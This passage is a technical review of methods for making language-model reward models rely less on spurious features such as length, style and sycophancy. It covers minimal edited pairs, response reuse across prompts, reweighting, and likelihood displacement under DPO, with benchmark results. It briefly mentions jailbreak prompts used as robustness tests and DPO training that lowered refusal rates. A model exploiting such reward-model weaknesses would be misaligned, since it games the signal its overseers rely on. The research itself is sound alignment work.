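CROME's average as a pairwise model varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so its 5.3-point lead over RRM is not noise. More than 90% of that lead comes from safety and reasoning. Chat-Hard contains tempting wrong answers, so a model that relies less on style should gain most there. But when Srivastava and colleagues tested both kinds of reward model on three base models, CROME scored 1.0 to 3.3 points below RRM on Chat-Hard in three of the six settings.

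On RewardBench 2, CROME scored 63.6% overall, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for the baseline. On mathematics it scored 61.8%, below both RRM (66.1%) and the baseline (63.9%), so its gain in reasoning did not carry over. It also scored lowest on prompts with precise instructions.

Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its published description. CROME beat RRM on 21 of the 23 transformations they used, with an average lead of 9.1 points across all 23. About three fifths of that lead comes from three transformations that put a jailbreak prompt before a safety question, where CROME led by 51, 50 and 28 points. Over the other 20, its average lead is 4.1 points, less than its lead on the original pairs. By the paper's measure, CROME lost 19.8% of its accuracy under the transformations and RRM lost 21.5%, a modest improvement in robustness. CROME beat RRM by 24.5 points when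 the mathematics answers swapped formats, but trailed it by 31.1 points when the wrong code followed the right code in the same response.

The most direct evidence about a spurious feature concerns length. In 761 RewardBench pairs, the correct response is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The baseline ranked 63.5% of these pairs correctly, RRM 67.7% and CROME 83.2%. The safety gain may again explain some of this improvement, because a refusal is often both correct and short. On ordinary data, the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, CROME was nearly as accurate as the baseline (74.0% versus 74.6%).

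Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N responses and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 then compared the picks on 2,985 prompts. With four responses, it preferred CROME's pick in 28% of cases and the baseline's in 14%, and called the rest ties. With 32 responses, the figures were 45% and 22%. Excluding ties, CROME won about two thirds of the comparisons at every N, so its advantage did not grow with N. Its picks were also correct more often on grade-school mathematics problems.

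On harmful prompts, choosing among more responses made the results less safe with every reward model. With CROME, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.2% at N = 2 to 39.4% at N = 32. This was still lower than with the baseline (42.1%) or RRM (41.7%), and refusals of harmless prompts were about as common with CROME as with the other two.

### What do the minimal pairs contribute?

Srivastava and colleagues trained one version of CROME on minimal pairs without ties, and others with different kinds of tie. Besides the unrelated-question ties, they tried paraphrase ties, which pair a response with its own paraphrase, and matched-content ties, for which the editor gives the rejected response the content of the chosen one but tries to keep the rejected response's style. The table shows each version's lead over RRM in percentage points.

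| Constructed pairs | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs alone | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| With unrelated-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| With paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| With matched-content ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| With unrelated-question and matched-content ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

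The paper states that every version with ties did better than minimal pairs alone. On the RewardBench average, its figures support this only for the two versions with unrelated-question ties. The other two scored slightly lower than minimal pairs alone, by margins small enough to be noise. On reWordBench, three of the four versions with ties did better. The first two values in the reWordBench column may be swapped, because the paper elsewhere gives 9.1 for unrelated-question ties. If they are, all four versions did better.

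The safety gain is almost the same in every row, so it must come from the edited responses, not the ties. The large differences are on Chat-Hard, where minimal pairs alone left accuracy at about 65%, just above the baseline's 63%, and unrelated-question ties raised it to about 73%. The theory predicts this if Chat-Hard measures reliance on style, because only the ties put direct pressure on spurious weights.

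The failure of the paraphrase ties also fits this explanation. The paraphrasing model was instructed to keep the style, so the two responses in each tie differ little in the features the tie is supposed to neutralise. By contrast, an unrelated-question tie keeps all the differences between two separate responses, or between a response and its edited version.

The Chat-Hard result may have another explanation. Training with mismatched questions may teach a model to penalize responses that don't answer the prompt. That would help with the category's altered-instruction examples even if the model relied on style as much as before. RRM, which also uses mismatched prompts, also does well on Chat-Hard.

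### Knowledge from the editor

When Gemini makes an answer less accurate, the resulting pair gives the reward model an example of a factual error. The gains in safety and reasoning may come from information from Gemini about harmful requests and faulty arguments, rather than from the reward model relying less on spurious features.

Srivastava and colleagues offer two replies. They repeated the experiment with a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B, and CROME still scored higher than RRM on RewardBench (85.2% to 82.5%) and did better on 18 of the 23 reWordBench transformations. They also had the editors judge the RewardBench pairs directly, and each editor scored lower than the reward model trained on its edits (85.0% to 87.9% for Gemini, and 83.0% to 85.2% for Gemma-3-27B).

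Neither reply rules out that the editor passed knowledge to the reward model. Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the reward model, and switching to it as the editor cut CROME's gain over the baseline from 7.2 to 4.5 points. The reward model also learned from UltraFeedback, so it could outperform the editor overall even if some of its knowledge came from the editor. On safety, the baseline scored 76%, Gemini 86% and the CROME model 87%, roughly as expected if the edits had passed on Gemini's judgement.

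A test with different starting data also suggests that much of CROME's original safety gain came from filling a gap in UltraFeedback. When Srivastava and colleagues started with 20,000 pairs from the Skywork collection instead, the baseline already scored 88.7% on safety. CROME's lead over RRM shrank from 12.4 points to 1.2 on safety, and from 5.3 to 1.8 on average.

Extra data does not explain CROME's lead, because RRM's score stayed at 82.6% when it was given 50% more data. The choice of qualities does matter, since replacing them with five spurious attributes, including emojis, length and passive voice, lowered the RewardBench average by 4.6 points. The lower average would still be about two points above the baseline, so part of the gain does not depend on choosing the right qualities.

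A more decisive test would compare CROME with a reward model trained on ordinary pairs labeled by the same editor. If CROME still did better with the same number of pairs, the advantage would come from how it constructs them.

### Reusing responses across prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, looked for a way to remove unknown features without any editing. For each prompt, they borrow the responses that belong to two other prompts, chosen at random, and label the new pairs by two rules:

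- If only one response belongs to the prompt, it wins.
- If neither does, the pair is a tie.

Each original pair yields eight new pairs of the first kind and six ties. A long, neatly formatted response that wins under its own prompt loses under other prompts. As a result, any feature that a model could detect without reading the prompt predicts the winner less well, even if no one has identified that feature. The method cannot do the same for agreement with the user's opinion, because detecting it requires reading the prompt.

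Most of the new pairs are easy, because an on-topic response usually stands out. The researchers therefore filter out pairs that an ordinary model already gets right with confidence, as CROME later did. The remaining pairs tend to be ones where the off-topic response has more of whatever features the ordinary model rewards, so they target spurious features without anyone having to identify them. The response lengths are consistent with this. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but after the additions, chosen responses were shorter than rejected ones on average.

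The expanded data had 2.4 million pairs, up from about 700,000. For a pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy in the Chat-Hard category rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy in the reasoning category fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by features unrelated to the prompt.

They then used each reward model to rank a chatbot's responses and trained the chatbot on the best and worst ones with DPO. The table compares the trained chatbots' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests.

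| Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

The plain win rate rose by only about two points, so most of the adjusted gain comes from writing shorter answers of similar appeal. ODIN, which targets only length, achieved about four fifths of that gain, so the test provides little evidence about unknown features. Leaving out the ties made almost no difference, which makes sense if the filtered on-topic pairs already act as aimed pairs.

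The shorter answers may also depend on the data. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments with UltraFeedback, RRM raised the adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 56.2%, but the average answer grew from 3,572 to 3,774 characters. CROME reached a win rate of 59.9% with an average answer of 3,445 characters.

A planted phrase gives a better test. Liu and colleagues took the opening phrase used by Yang and colleagues, added it to about 10% of the chosen responses, and retrained both RRM and the baseline. They then inserted the phrase at random into a chatbot's responses and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the baseline, although nothing in the method refers to the phrase. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that borrowing responses from other prompts is effective. However, a fixed phrase is a favourable case because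 it is the same under every prompt.

### Reweighting pairs and changing the objective

Two other methods do not train on constructed pairs, but both need a list of suspected features. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing pairs and changes their weights. It uses simple rules to alter the formatting, tone or stock phrases of the chosen response without changing its main content. If this shifts the margin a lot or reverses the ranking, the pair gets less weight. For example, an average shift of 0.6 with no reversals gives a weight of 0.4, and no weight falls below 0.1. The altered responses never enter the training data, so a faulty edit can give a pair the wrong weight but cannot add a wrong label.

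With a 4-billion-parameter model, DynaCF raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% where style was misleading and from 74.4% to 78.2% where styles matched. Where style was helpful, accuracy barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.1%. *Patterning in Practice* found a trade-off between misleading and helpful style, but DynaCF's gain where styles matched suggests that it also improved judgement of content. When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on misleading pairs fell to 38.5%, below the baseline. Measuring that early misses cues that the model has not yet learned to rely on.

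*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, a method unrelated to the dataset of that name, which adds penalties to the training loss. One penalty discourages correlation between reward scores and a set of features that includes length, vocabulary variety and sycophancy. Another encourages a slightly larger margin between the scores of two responses when they are alike in those features, which gives more influence to pairs that are already close to minimal.

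PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, versus 84.7% for ordinary training. Ye and colleagues also list RRM at 84.2%, but with a different base model.

On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, yet it was only 46.9% accurate where style was misleading. Both can be true because the correlation is measured across responses to different prompts, while accuracy depends on comparing responses to the same prompt. A model could give lower scores to all responses to prompts that call for long answers, which would hide the correlation with length, and still always prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

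## Are edited pairs unnatural, and does that harm the reward model?

Edited pairs usually differ in more ways than their makers intended, and classifiers can often distinguish edited text from unedited text. There is less evidence that this harms reward models. In the closest thing to a direct test, models trained only on edited pairs were less accurate on natural pairs than models trained on natural data, but adding edited pairs to natural ones generally raised accuracy.

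### Three ways to get closely matched pairs

The most expensive way to make edited pairs is to have people correct responses. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA project that recruited more than 7,000 annotators. Three to five of them commented on each response, and a separate group edited it using the comments of the three who agreed most. The final dataset has 14,461 edited responses.

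Each editor also wrote a summary of the changes. A language model compared the summary with the comments and discarded any comment that the editor had ignored. This filter checks whether the editor made the requested changes, but not whether the editor changed anything else. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and fixed whatever they thought needed fixing. Even the good edits are often not minimal, because each one draws on an average of 2.3 comments.

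Language models edit more cheaply (CROME's bill was about $120), but they tend to change too much. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, asked GPT-4-turbo to make minimal improvements to 32,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of all the distinct tokens in a pair, 43% appeared in both the answer and its revision, compared with 39% for two separate Llama answers to the same prompt. In their printed example, the revision corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three, but also adds praise for the city's cooking and drops the closing question.

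Tighter instructions may help. He and colleagues first have a language model quote the passages that show the attribute, then tell the rewriter to change only those passages unless the answer would otherwise stop making sense. The rewriter must preserve everything else, including errors.

A developer can edit surface features without a rewriter. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses fixed rules to delete formatting, closing summaries, disclaimers and similar material, and leaves the remaining wording unchanged. In a check of 10,907 responses that had lost a summary, none had lost its answer line. The disclaimer rule was less reliable, and about 13% of the sentences it deleted were not disclaimers. Rules like these can produce ties, but they cannot make an argument subtly worse.

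The third way is to generate several natural responses and pick two that are close. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sample five responses to each prompt and choose the pair with the highest value of

(σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability gap + 1).

The reward gap is the difference between the scores that an existing reward model gives the two responses. The edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The probability gap is the difference between the log-probabilities that the language model assigns to the two responses.

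With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, this selection reduced the average edit distance only from 427 to 370 tokens. Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. About 42% of these differences concerned quality and favoured the chosen response, almost the same share as before selection.

Choosing pairs by closeness alone worked badly, because responses that are close in wording are often close in quality too. A chatbot trained on pairs chosen by the full formula had a length-adjusted win rate of 22.4% on AlpacaEval. When the formula left out the reward gap, the win rate was 14.8%, little better than the 12.6% before training. But the reward gap comes from an existing reward model, so if that model favours lists, the selected pairs will favour them too.

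### When other attributes change with the edit

An edit that improves a response may also make it longer. In HelpSteer3, edited answers to general questions were on average 34 characters longer than the originals, but edited code answers were 782 characters longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors added comments, explanations and code for special cases. A reward model trained to prefer the edited code could learn to reward length.

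For general questions, the average change in length is small, but individual changes are large in both directions, with a standard deviation of 758 characters. These changes are less of a problem, because length does not predict the label if the better response is shorter about as often as it is longer.

Careless editing can also create a length difference. When editors ignored the comments, they shortened responses by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Good edits of the same responses added 32 characters. If a dataset pairs the two and uses the good edit as the chosen response, the chosen responses will be about 155 characters longer on average.

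A developer can detect such changes by measuring length and formatting before and after the edit. Changes in tone or completeness are harder to measure.

### When the edit leaves a mark

Even an edit that changes only the intended attribute may leave traces of the editor's style. If the edited response is always the rejected one, those traces predict the label.

The worked example shows what this does to the weights. Take the 100 ordinary pairs and add 100 minimal pairs, each made by a language model that damaged or improved one response without changing its length. Suppose the reward model can detect the rewriter's style, and let *d* be the number of points it takes off for that style. The margin is a + d when the rewritten response is the worse one and a − d when it is the better one. Ordinary responses do not have this style. Exact logistic regression gives these weights:

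| Minimal pairs added | Weight on content (*a*) | Weight on length (*b*) | Penalty for the rewriter's style (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.85 | none |
| Rewritten response always worse | 1.39 | 0.85 | grows without limit |
| Rewritten response worse in 90%, better in 10% | 2.00 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| Rewritten response worse in half, better in half | 2.35 | 1.27 | 0 |

In the second row, the model can reduce its loss on the edited pairs to almost zero by increasing *d*. These pairs then stop affecting the content weight, which ends up where it would have been without them. From the 100 minimal pairs, the model has learned only to penalise the rewriter's style, and it may then penalise natural answers that resemble that style.

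The example assumes that the model always recognises the rewriter's style. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a simple logistic regression distinguished AI-edited text from human-written text with 69.8% accuracy, and the best neural detector reached 93.1%. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), GPT-4o edited human peer reviews to four degrees. Detectors could largely rank the reviews by the amount of editing, but they often missed the lightly edited ones. Humans wrote the originals in both studies, and a rewriter's style may stand out less when a chatbot wrote the original.

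In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer, without preference labels, to measure how well the prompt can be reconstructed from a response. On 300 pairs, it scored the original response above GPT-4o-mini's rewrite up to 87.7% of the time. It scored chosen responses above rejected ones only about half the time. If a dataset always labelled the rewrite as rejected, this scorer would get nearly nine in ten labels right even though it can barely predict which responses people prefer. However, GPT-4o-mini was told to change the style, so a careful minimal edit should be harder to detect.

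### The same problem with two chatbots

Natural responses can carry a similar mark when a large model writes every chosen response and a smaller model writes every rejected one. Any difference between the two models' habits then predicts the label, as *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows. Blank and colleagues linked this design to sycophancy.

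Suppose a feature appears in a share p(chosen) of the chosen responses and a share p(rejected) of the rejected ones. A classifier that looks only at this feature, and guesses when the two responses match, has an accuracy of

½ + ½ |p(chosen) − p(rejected)|.

If the large model uses lists in 90% of its answers and the small one in 30%, lists alone predict 80% of the labels. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this. If the large model uses more lists than the small one in mathematics but fewer in conversation, list use may look harmless across the whole dataset, but a reward model could still use it in each subject separately.

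Curci and colleagues prove the formula for responses that the two models write independently. It also holds for edited pairs, because the accuracy depends only on the difference between the two shares. If the feature is "a language model rewrote this" and the rewritten response always loses, the shares are 0 and 1, so the accuracy is 100%.

The researchers then trained several language models with DPO. One dataset had responses from many models, judged by a language model. The others had the same prompts but only two response writers. Training accuracy, which is how often the model's implied scores favour the chosen response, was about 27% higher on the two-writer data, and the margins were larger. But the trained models did not perform better. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, on seven benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and code.

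| Model trained | Many writers and a judge | Two writers, average of five pairs | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.8 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Length was an obvious cue in some of the pairs. Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's 82% of the time. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such gap, yet they produced similarly small gains. For one OLMo 2 pair, the researchers trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of mathematics answers, such as bold text and boxed results. When given one chosen and one rejected response at random, it ranked the chosen one higher 83% of the time. For another pair of writers, included as an extreme case, it did so 100% of the time.

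The two-writer data also lacked a judge, so some of its labels may have been wrong. The last column supports Curci and colleagues' explanation, because using nine writers raised the average for three of the four models without adding a judge. But the change also brought in writers of different ability, and the researchers did not remove the formatting cues and retrain.

Huang and Goyal took one response from Gemma 2 and one from Mistral for each prompt, then labelled the same pairs in two ways. When Gemma's response always won, a small Llama 3.2 model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.2% before training to 10.3%. When a reward model chose the winners, it rose to 20.0%, although Gemma's response still won about 70% of the time. The responses were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference, but better labels may account for some of it.

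### Does training on edited pairs carry over to natural ones?

Edited responses may also be unlike anything a chatbot would normally write. Kim and colleagues argue that this is necessary. They picture natural responses as a thin surface in a space whose dimensions are content and length. Moving along the surface to a longer response usually changes the content too. They compare this to editing a photograph, where changing the hairstyle may also change the person's apparent gender. To isolate the effect of length, one needs a response with the same content but a different length, which lies off the surface.

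Natural data provide little information about length alone, for the reason the argument gives, but length and content are less closely linked than it implies. In the worked example, the better response is the shorter one in 38 of every 100 ordinary pairs. Using pairs outside the natural range also has a drawback, because a reward model may learn to ignore only the kind of padding that GPT-4o-mini adds on request.

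Minimal edits may be less likely than large ones to harm the reward model by making responses unnatural. Most reward models score one response at a time, so only the individual responses need to look natural, and changing one date in a natural answer usually leaves it looking natural. For a pairwise model, the pair itself would be unusual, because natural pairs are rarely almost identical.

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the concern directly. A language model answers a prompt, then writes a second answer with instructions to make it better or worse in qualities such as relevance and completeness, so the label is fixed before the second answer exists. For comparison, the same model wrote two answers separately and then judged which was better. The table shows how accurately a reward model built on Google's small Gemini Nano 2 ranked pairs from the original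 datasets.

| Training pairs | Question answering | General requests | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 67.6% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| Unedited synthetic pairs | 59.4% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Edited synthetic pairs | 60.6% | 79.3% | 73.4% |
| Original and unedited synthetic pairs | 65.2% | 89.1% | 79.7% |
| Original and edited synthetic pairs | 68.4% | 94.1% | 82.8% |

Training on edited pairs alone lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points compared with training on the original data. Editing cannot be the only reason, because training on unedited synthetic pairs did even worse. Adding edited pairs to the original data raised accuracy on all three datasets, while adding unedited synthetic pairs lowered it. Two other Google models showed the same pattern.

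Shen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Editing makes the second answer less natural than one produced separately, but it makes the label more reliable, because a judge comparing two separate answers often picks the wrong winner. In these experiments, reliable labels seem to have mattered more.

The prompts asked for changes in several qualities at once to make the two answers clearly different, so the edits were not minimal. The test shows that a reward model can learn something useful from edited text, but it does not show how well minimal pairs would work.

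### Which safeguards work?

Editing in both directions is the most direct way to keep a reward model from penalising the rewriter's style. In the worked example, the penalty falls to zero when half the edits improve a response and half damage it. Srivastava and colleagues and He and colleagues both edit in both directions, the latter by adding an attribute to one response and removing it from the other. But this cancels only the traces that both kinds of edit leave. If a rewriter adds polite phrases only when it improves an answer, those phrases still predict the label.

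It is unclear how much the safeguard matters. Shen and colleagues tried always marking a good existing response as chosen and its edited copy as rejected. With the smaller Gemini Nano 1, accuracy was 68.8% on question answering, 89.5% on general requests and 79.3% on summaries. The usual version, which fixed in advance whether each edit should improve or damage the answer, scored 68.0%, 90.2% and 77.3%. Both did better than the original data alone (63.7%, 79.7% and 74.6%), so the model had not merely learned to detect editing. However, the existing responses were high quality, which may have hidden some harm.

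Rewriting both responses, as RATE does, would largely remove the style difference that editing introduces, but it requires another edit, which could accidentally change the content. It also leaves no natural response in the pair, so developers who train on such pairs would have more reason to include natural data.

**Mixing in natural pairs** helped in Shen and colleagues' experiments, and it trains the model on the kinds of responses it will have to score. It does not solve the problem of editing marks. Half the data in the worked example are already natural pairs, but they have no effect on *d* because neither response has the rewriter's style.

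Filtering the edited pairs had a smaller effect than giving the editor clear instructions. When Shen and colleagues skipped their automatic quality check, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on question answering and 1.2 on general requests, and did not change on summaries. When they removed the list of qualities from the editing prompt, it fell by 4.3 points on question answering, 2.0 on general requests and 1.6 on summaries. An automatic filter can also miss the same problems the editor misses, as Kim and colleagues' classifier probably did.

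Checking a small sample by hand can be more useful. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* spot-checked 110 rewrites and tightened several deletion rules as a result.

### Can people judge nearly identical responses?

New human judgements could catch edits that accidentally made a response better or worse, but only if people can judge such close pairs reliably. That seems to depend on what the edit changed. Gardner and colleagues' experts labelled edited film reviews about as accurately as the originals, because the edit reversed a clear opinion. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where the edits changed length or flattery, the three judges agreed no more often than they would by chance.

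*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied pairs that were close in quality, though not necessarily in wording. Ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, for 75 comparisons in total. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had first called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to establish the size of the difference, but the researchers considered the slight preferences unreliable and left them out of their tests.

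Raters can disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people differ over how long, technical or formatted an answer should be, and that they may miss errors or disagree about how serious those errors are.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who switched between the two responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often, which the researchers interpret as a sign of indecision. Raters who reread a response agreed more often. Someone looking for one changed word in two long answers may have to switch many times. Highlighting the change would make it easier to find, and raters could be asked whether the changed statement is true instead of which response they prefer overall. For a tie, they could be asked whether the edit removed or added anything useful.

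## What happens to a model trained on such pairs or on the resulting reward?

Developers can train a chatbot directly on minimal pairs with DPO, or train a reward model on the pairs and then optimise the chatbot for high scores. Direct training can make both the good and the bad response less likely, although small corrections have worked well in several experiments. The best evidence on training through a reward model comes from other ways of correcting a bias. In one experiment, penalising length shortened a chatbot's answers but also made its factual answers less accurate.

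### How the chosen response can lose probability

DPO gives each response *y* an implicit score,

r(y) = β ln(p(y) / p₀(y)),

where p(y) is the probability that the model writes *y*, p₀(y) is that probability before training, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss on the margin is the same as for a reward model. Consider this minimal pair:

- **Chosen:** Water boils at a lower temperature there. Pasta therefore takes longer.
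- **Rejected:** Water boils at a higher temperature there. Pasta therefore takes longer.

A language model writes from left to right, and ln p(y) is a sum with one term per word. The words "Water boils at a" have the same probability in both responses, so their terms cancel. Training then raises the probability of "lower" relative to "higher", as intended. The words after the edit are also the same, but they follow different words, so their terms don't cancel.

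Suppose the model gives "longer" a probability of 90% in the chosen response and 60% in the rejected one, where a shorter cooking time would make more sense. Training can reduce the loss by increasing the ratio of these probabilities from 1.5. Ideally it would raise the first and lower the second, but the model's internal states at this point are similar in the two responses, so changing one probability tends to change the other. If the log-odds of "longer" fall by 1 in both places, the probabilities become 77% and 36%. The ratio rises to 2.2 and the loss falls, even though the chosen response has become less likely.

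The push reverses if the later words fit the rejected response better. Training is therefore more likely to raise the probability of those words when someone makes the pair by correcting a bad answer, because they were written to follow the mistake. When someone damages a good answer instead, as in this example, the later words were written to follow the correct statement.

A separate reward model avoids this problem because lowering both scores by the same amount changes nothing. In DPO, the scores depend on probabilities, and any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses.

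### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They credit Pal and colleagues (2024) with suggesting that pairs with few edits cause it. Pal and colleagues also proposed an early remedy, a loss term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response.

Displacement can happen even when no text follows the edit. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

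Their explanation is geometric. A model stores a list of numbers for each word, and the word's score is the inner product of that list with the model's internal state. Training on this pair moves the state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Suppose the first number in each list stands for disagreement and the second for plainness, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). The direction is then (−1, 1), and one step along it changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. The model now favours "No" over "Never", but "Yes" has gained most. Training also changes the lists, which this example leaves out.

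The same thing happened in a more realistic test, in which Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. A reward model chose the preferred response in those pairs, but choosing at random gave similar results.

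A pair of equally good refusals with a randomly chosen winner is a tie, so this result is a warning for anyone who combines tie training with DPO. Including each tie twice, with each response as the winner once, should be safer. Every margin is zero when DPO begins, so the gradients from the two copies cancel at first, whereas a single random label moves the model immediately.

Similarity in wording did not predict displacement in ordinary data. Razin and colleagues grouped pairs from UltraFeedback by edit distance and trained on each group separately, and the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group. A measure based on internal states worked much better. It adds up the model's states over each response to get H(chosen) and H(rejected), then calculates

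H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen).

The chosen responses lost more probability when this value was higher. The two terms almost cancel for a near-identical pair. If the rejected response is the chosen one plus padding, the value is usually higher because the padding adds more positive terms. Pairs built to target length may therefore cause more displacement under DPO than minimal pairs do, although Razin and colleagues did not test constructed pairs.

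In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted values raised refusal rates. Adding a term for the chosen response's probability also prevented the fall in refusal rates, but raised them less.

### Changing the objective

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who had GPT-4-turbo revise Llama's answers, also changed the loss. One version of their anchored objective is

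loss = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected)).

The anchored loss pushes the chosen response above its starting probability and the rejected one below. Its first step is in the same direction as DPO's, but the two losses soon differ. If the chosen response still scores 0 and the rejected one has fallen to −4, the anchored loss pushes the chosen response up 14 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. DPO always pushes both responses equally hard. This fits *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), which tracked a small Qwen model during DPO and found that the chosen response's probability rose slowly before it fell.

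D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, on two sets of questions from MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers.

| Training pairs | DPO, June 2024 questions | Anchored, June 2024 | DPO, August 2024 questions | Anchored, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
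| Two answers by Llama, with GPT-4-turbo as judge | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Llama's answer and a separate answer by GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response in both the first and third rows, so the writer's strength cannot explain why revisions helped and separate answers did harm. The material that the revisions kept from the original answers seems to have mattered.

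The case for the anchored loss is weaker. The anchored loss beat DPO on the revisions by seven points on the June questions but by less than one on the August questions. Each figure also relies on the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by score on the same test. Averaged over all checkpoints, the anchored loss led by 4.6 points in June and 1.6 in August. The revisions are only loosely minimal, and they didn't keep answers short. On a separate test of open-ended requests, answers grew by 520 characters with the anchored loss and by 966 with DPO.

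Later work offers other remedies. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected response's score by a factor between 0 and 1, which weakens the downward push on text that the two responses share. Leaving shared words out of the loss altogether seems to make the model worse. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of sycophancy in conversations about autism care, tried this, and the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark fell from 92.3 to 87.9, while its answers became longer and more repetitive.

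*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs that are much closer to minimal. Its models extract structured records from text, and a rejected record may differ from the correct one in a single label. The researchers based 60% of the pairs on mistakes the model had made on held-out data, and the rest on ambiguities that experts had identified. Their loss adds a term that raises the probability of correct tokens when the model is unsure of them. On a dataset of scientific abstracts, scores for labels and relations were a relative 11.6% higher than before preference training. The method also beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison. Near-identical pairs can therefore work well, at least where there is one correct record and the loss includes a term that keeps its tokens probable.

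### Correcting false statements about images

Small corrections have also worked with nearly standard DPO. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), people corrected about 1,400 answers that a model called Muffin had given to questions about images. The corrected answer was the chosen response and Muffin's original was the rejected one. Corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages, so most pairs contained several edits. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The loss gave changed passages five times the weight of unchanged ones.

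Human annotators then checked 146 answers for false statements. The share with at least one error was 74.7% for Muffin and 55.5% for the final model. The corrections account for only half of that drop. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model on an existing set of questions about images, which alone lowered the share to 65.1%. For false claims about objects, the corrections seem to explain the whole improvement. The error rate was 33.6% for Muffin, 34.3% after the extra fine-tuning and 21.9% with the corrections.

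With plain DPO instead of the weighted loss, 57.5% of answers contained an error, compared with 55.5%. That is a difference of about three answers out of 146, so the weighting may have made little difference. Plain DPO did not fail on these pairs, even though they shared most of their text. The builders had corrected Muffin's own answers, so the words after each correction were originally written to follow the mistake. This is the safer direction in the calculation above.

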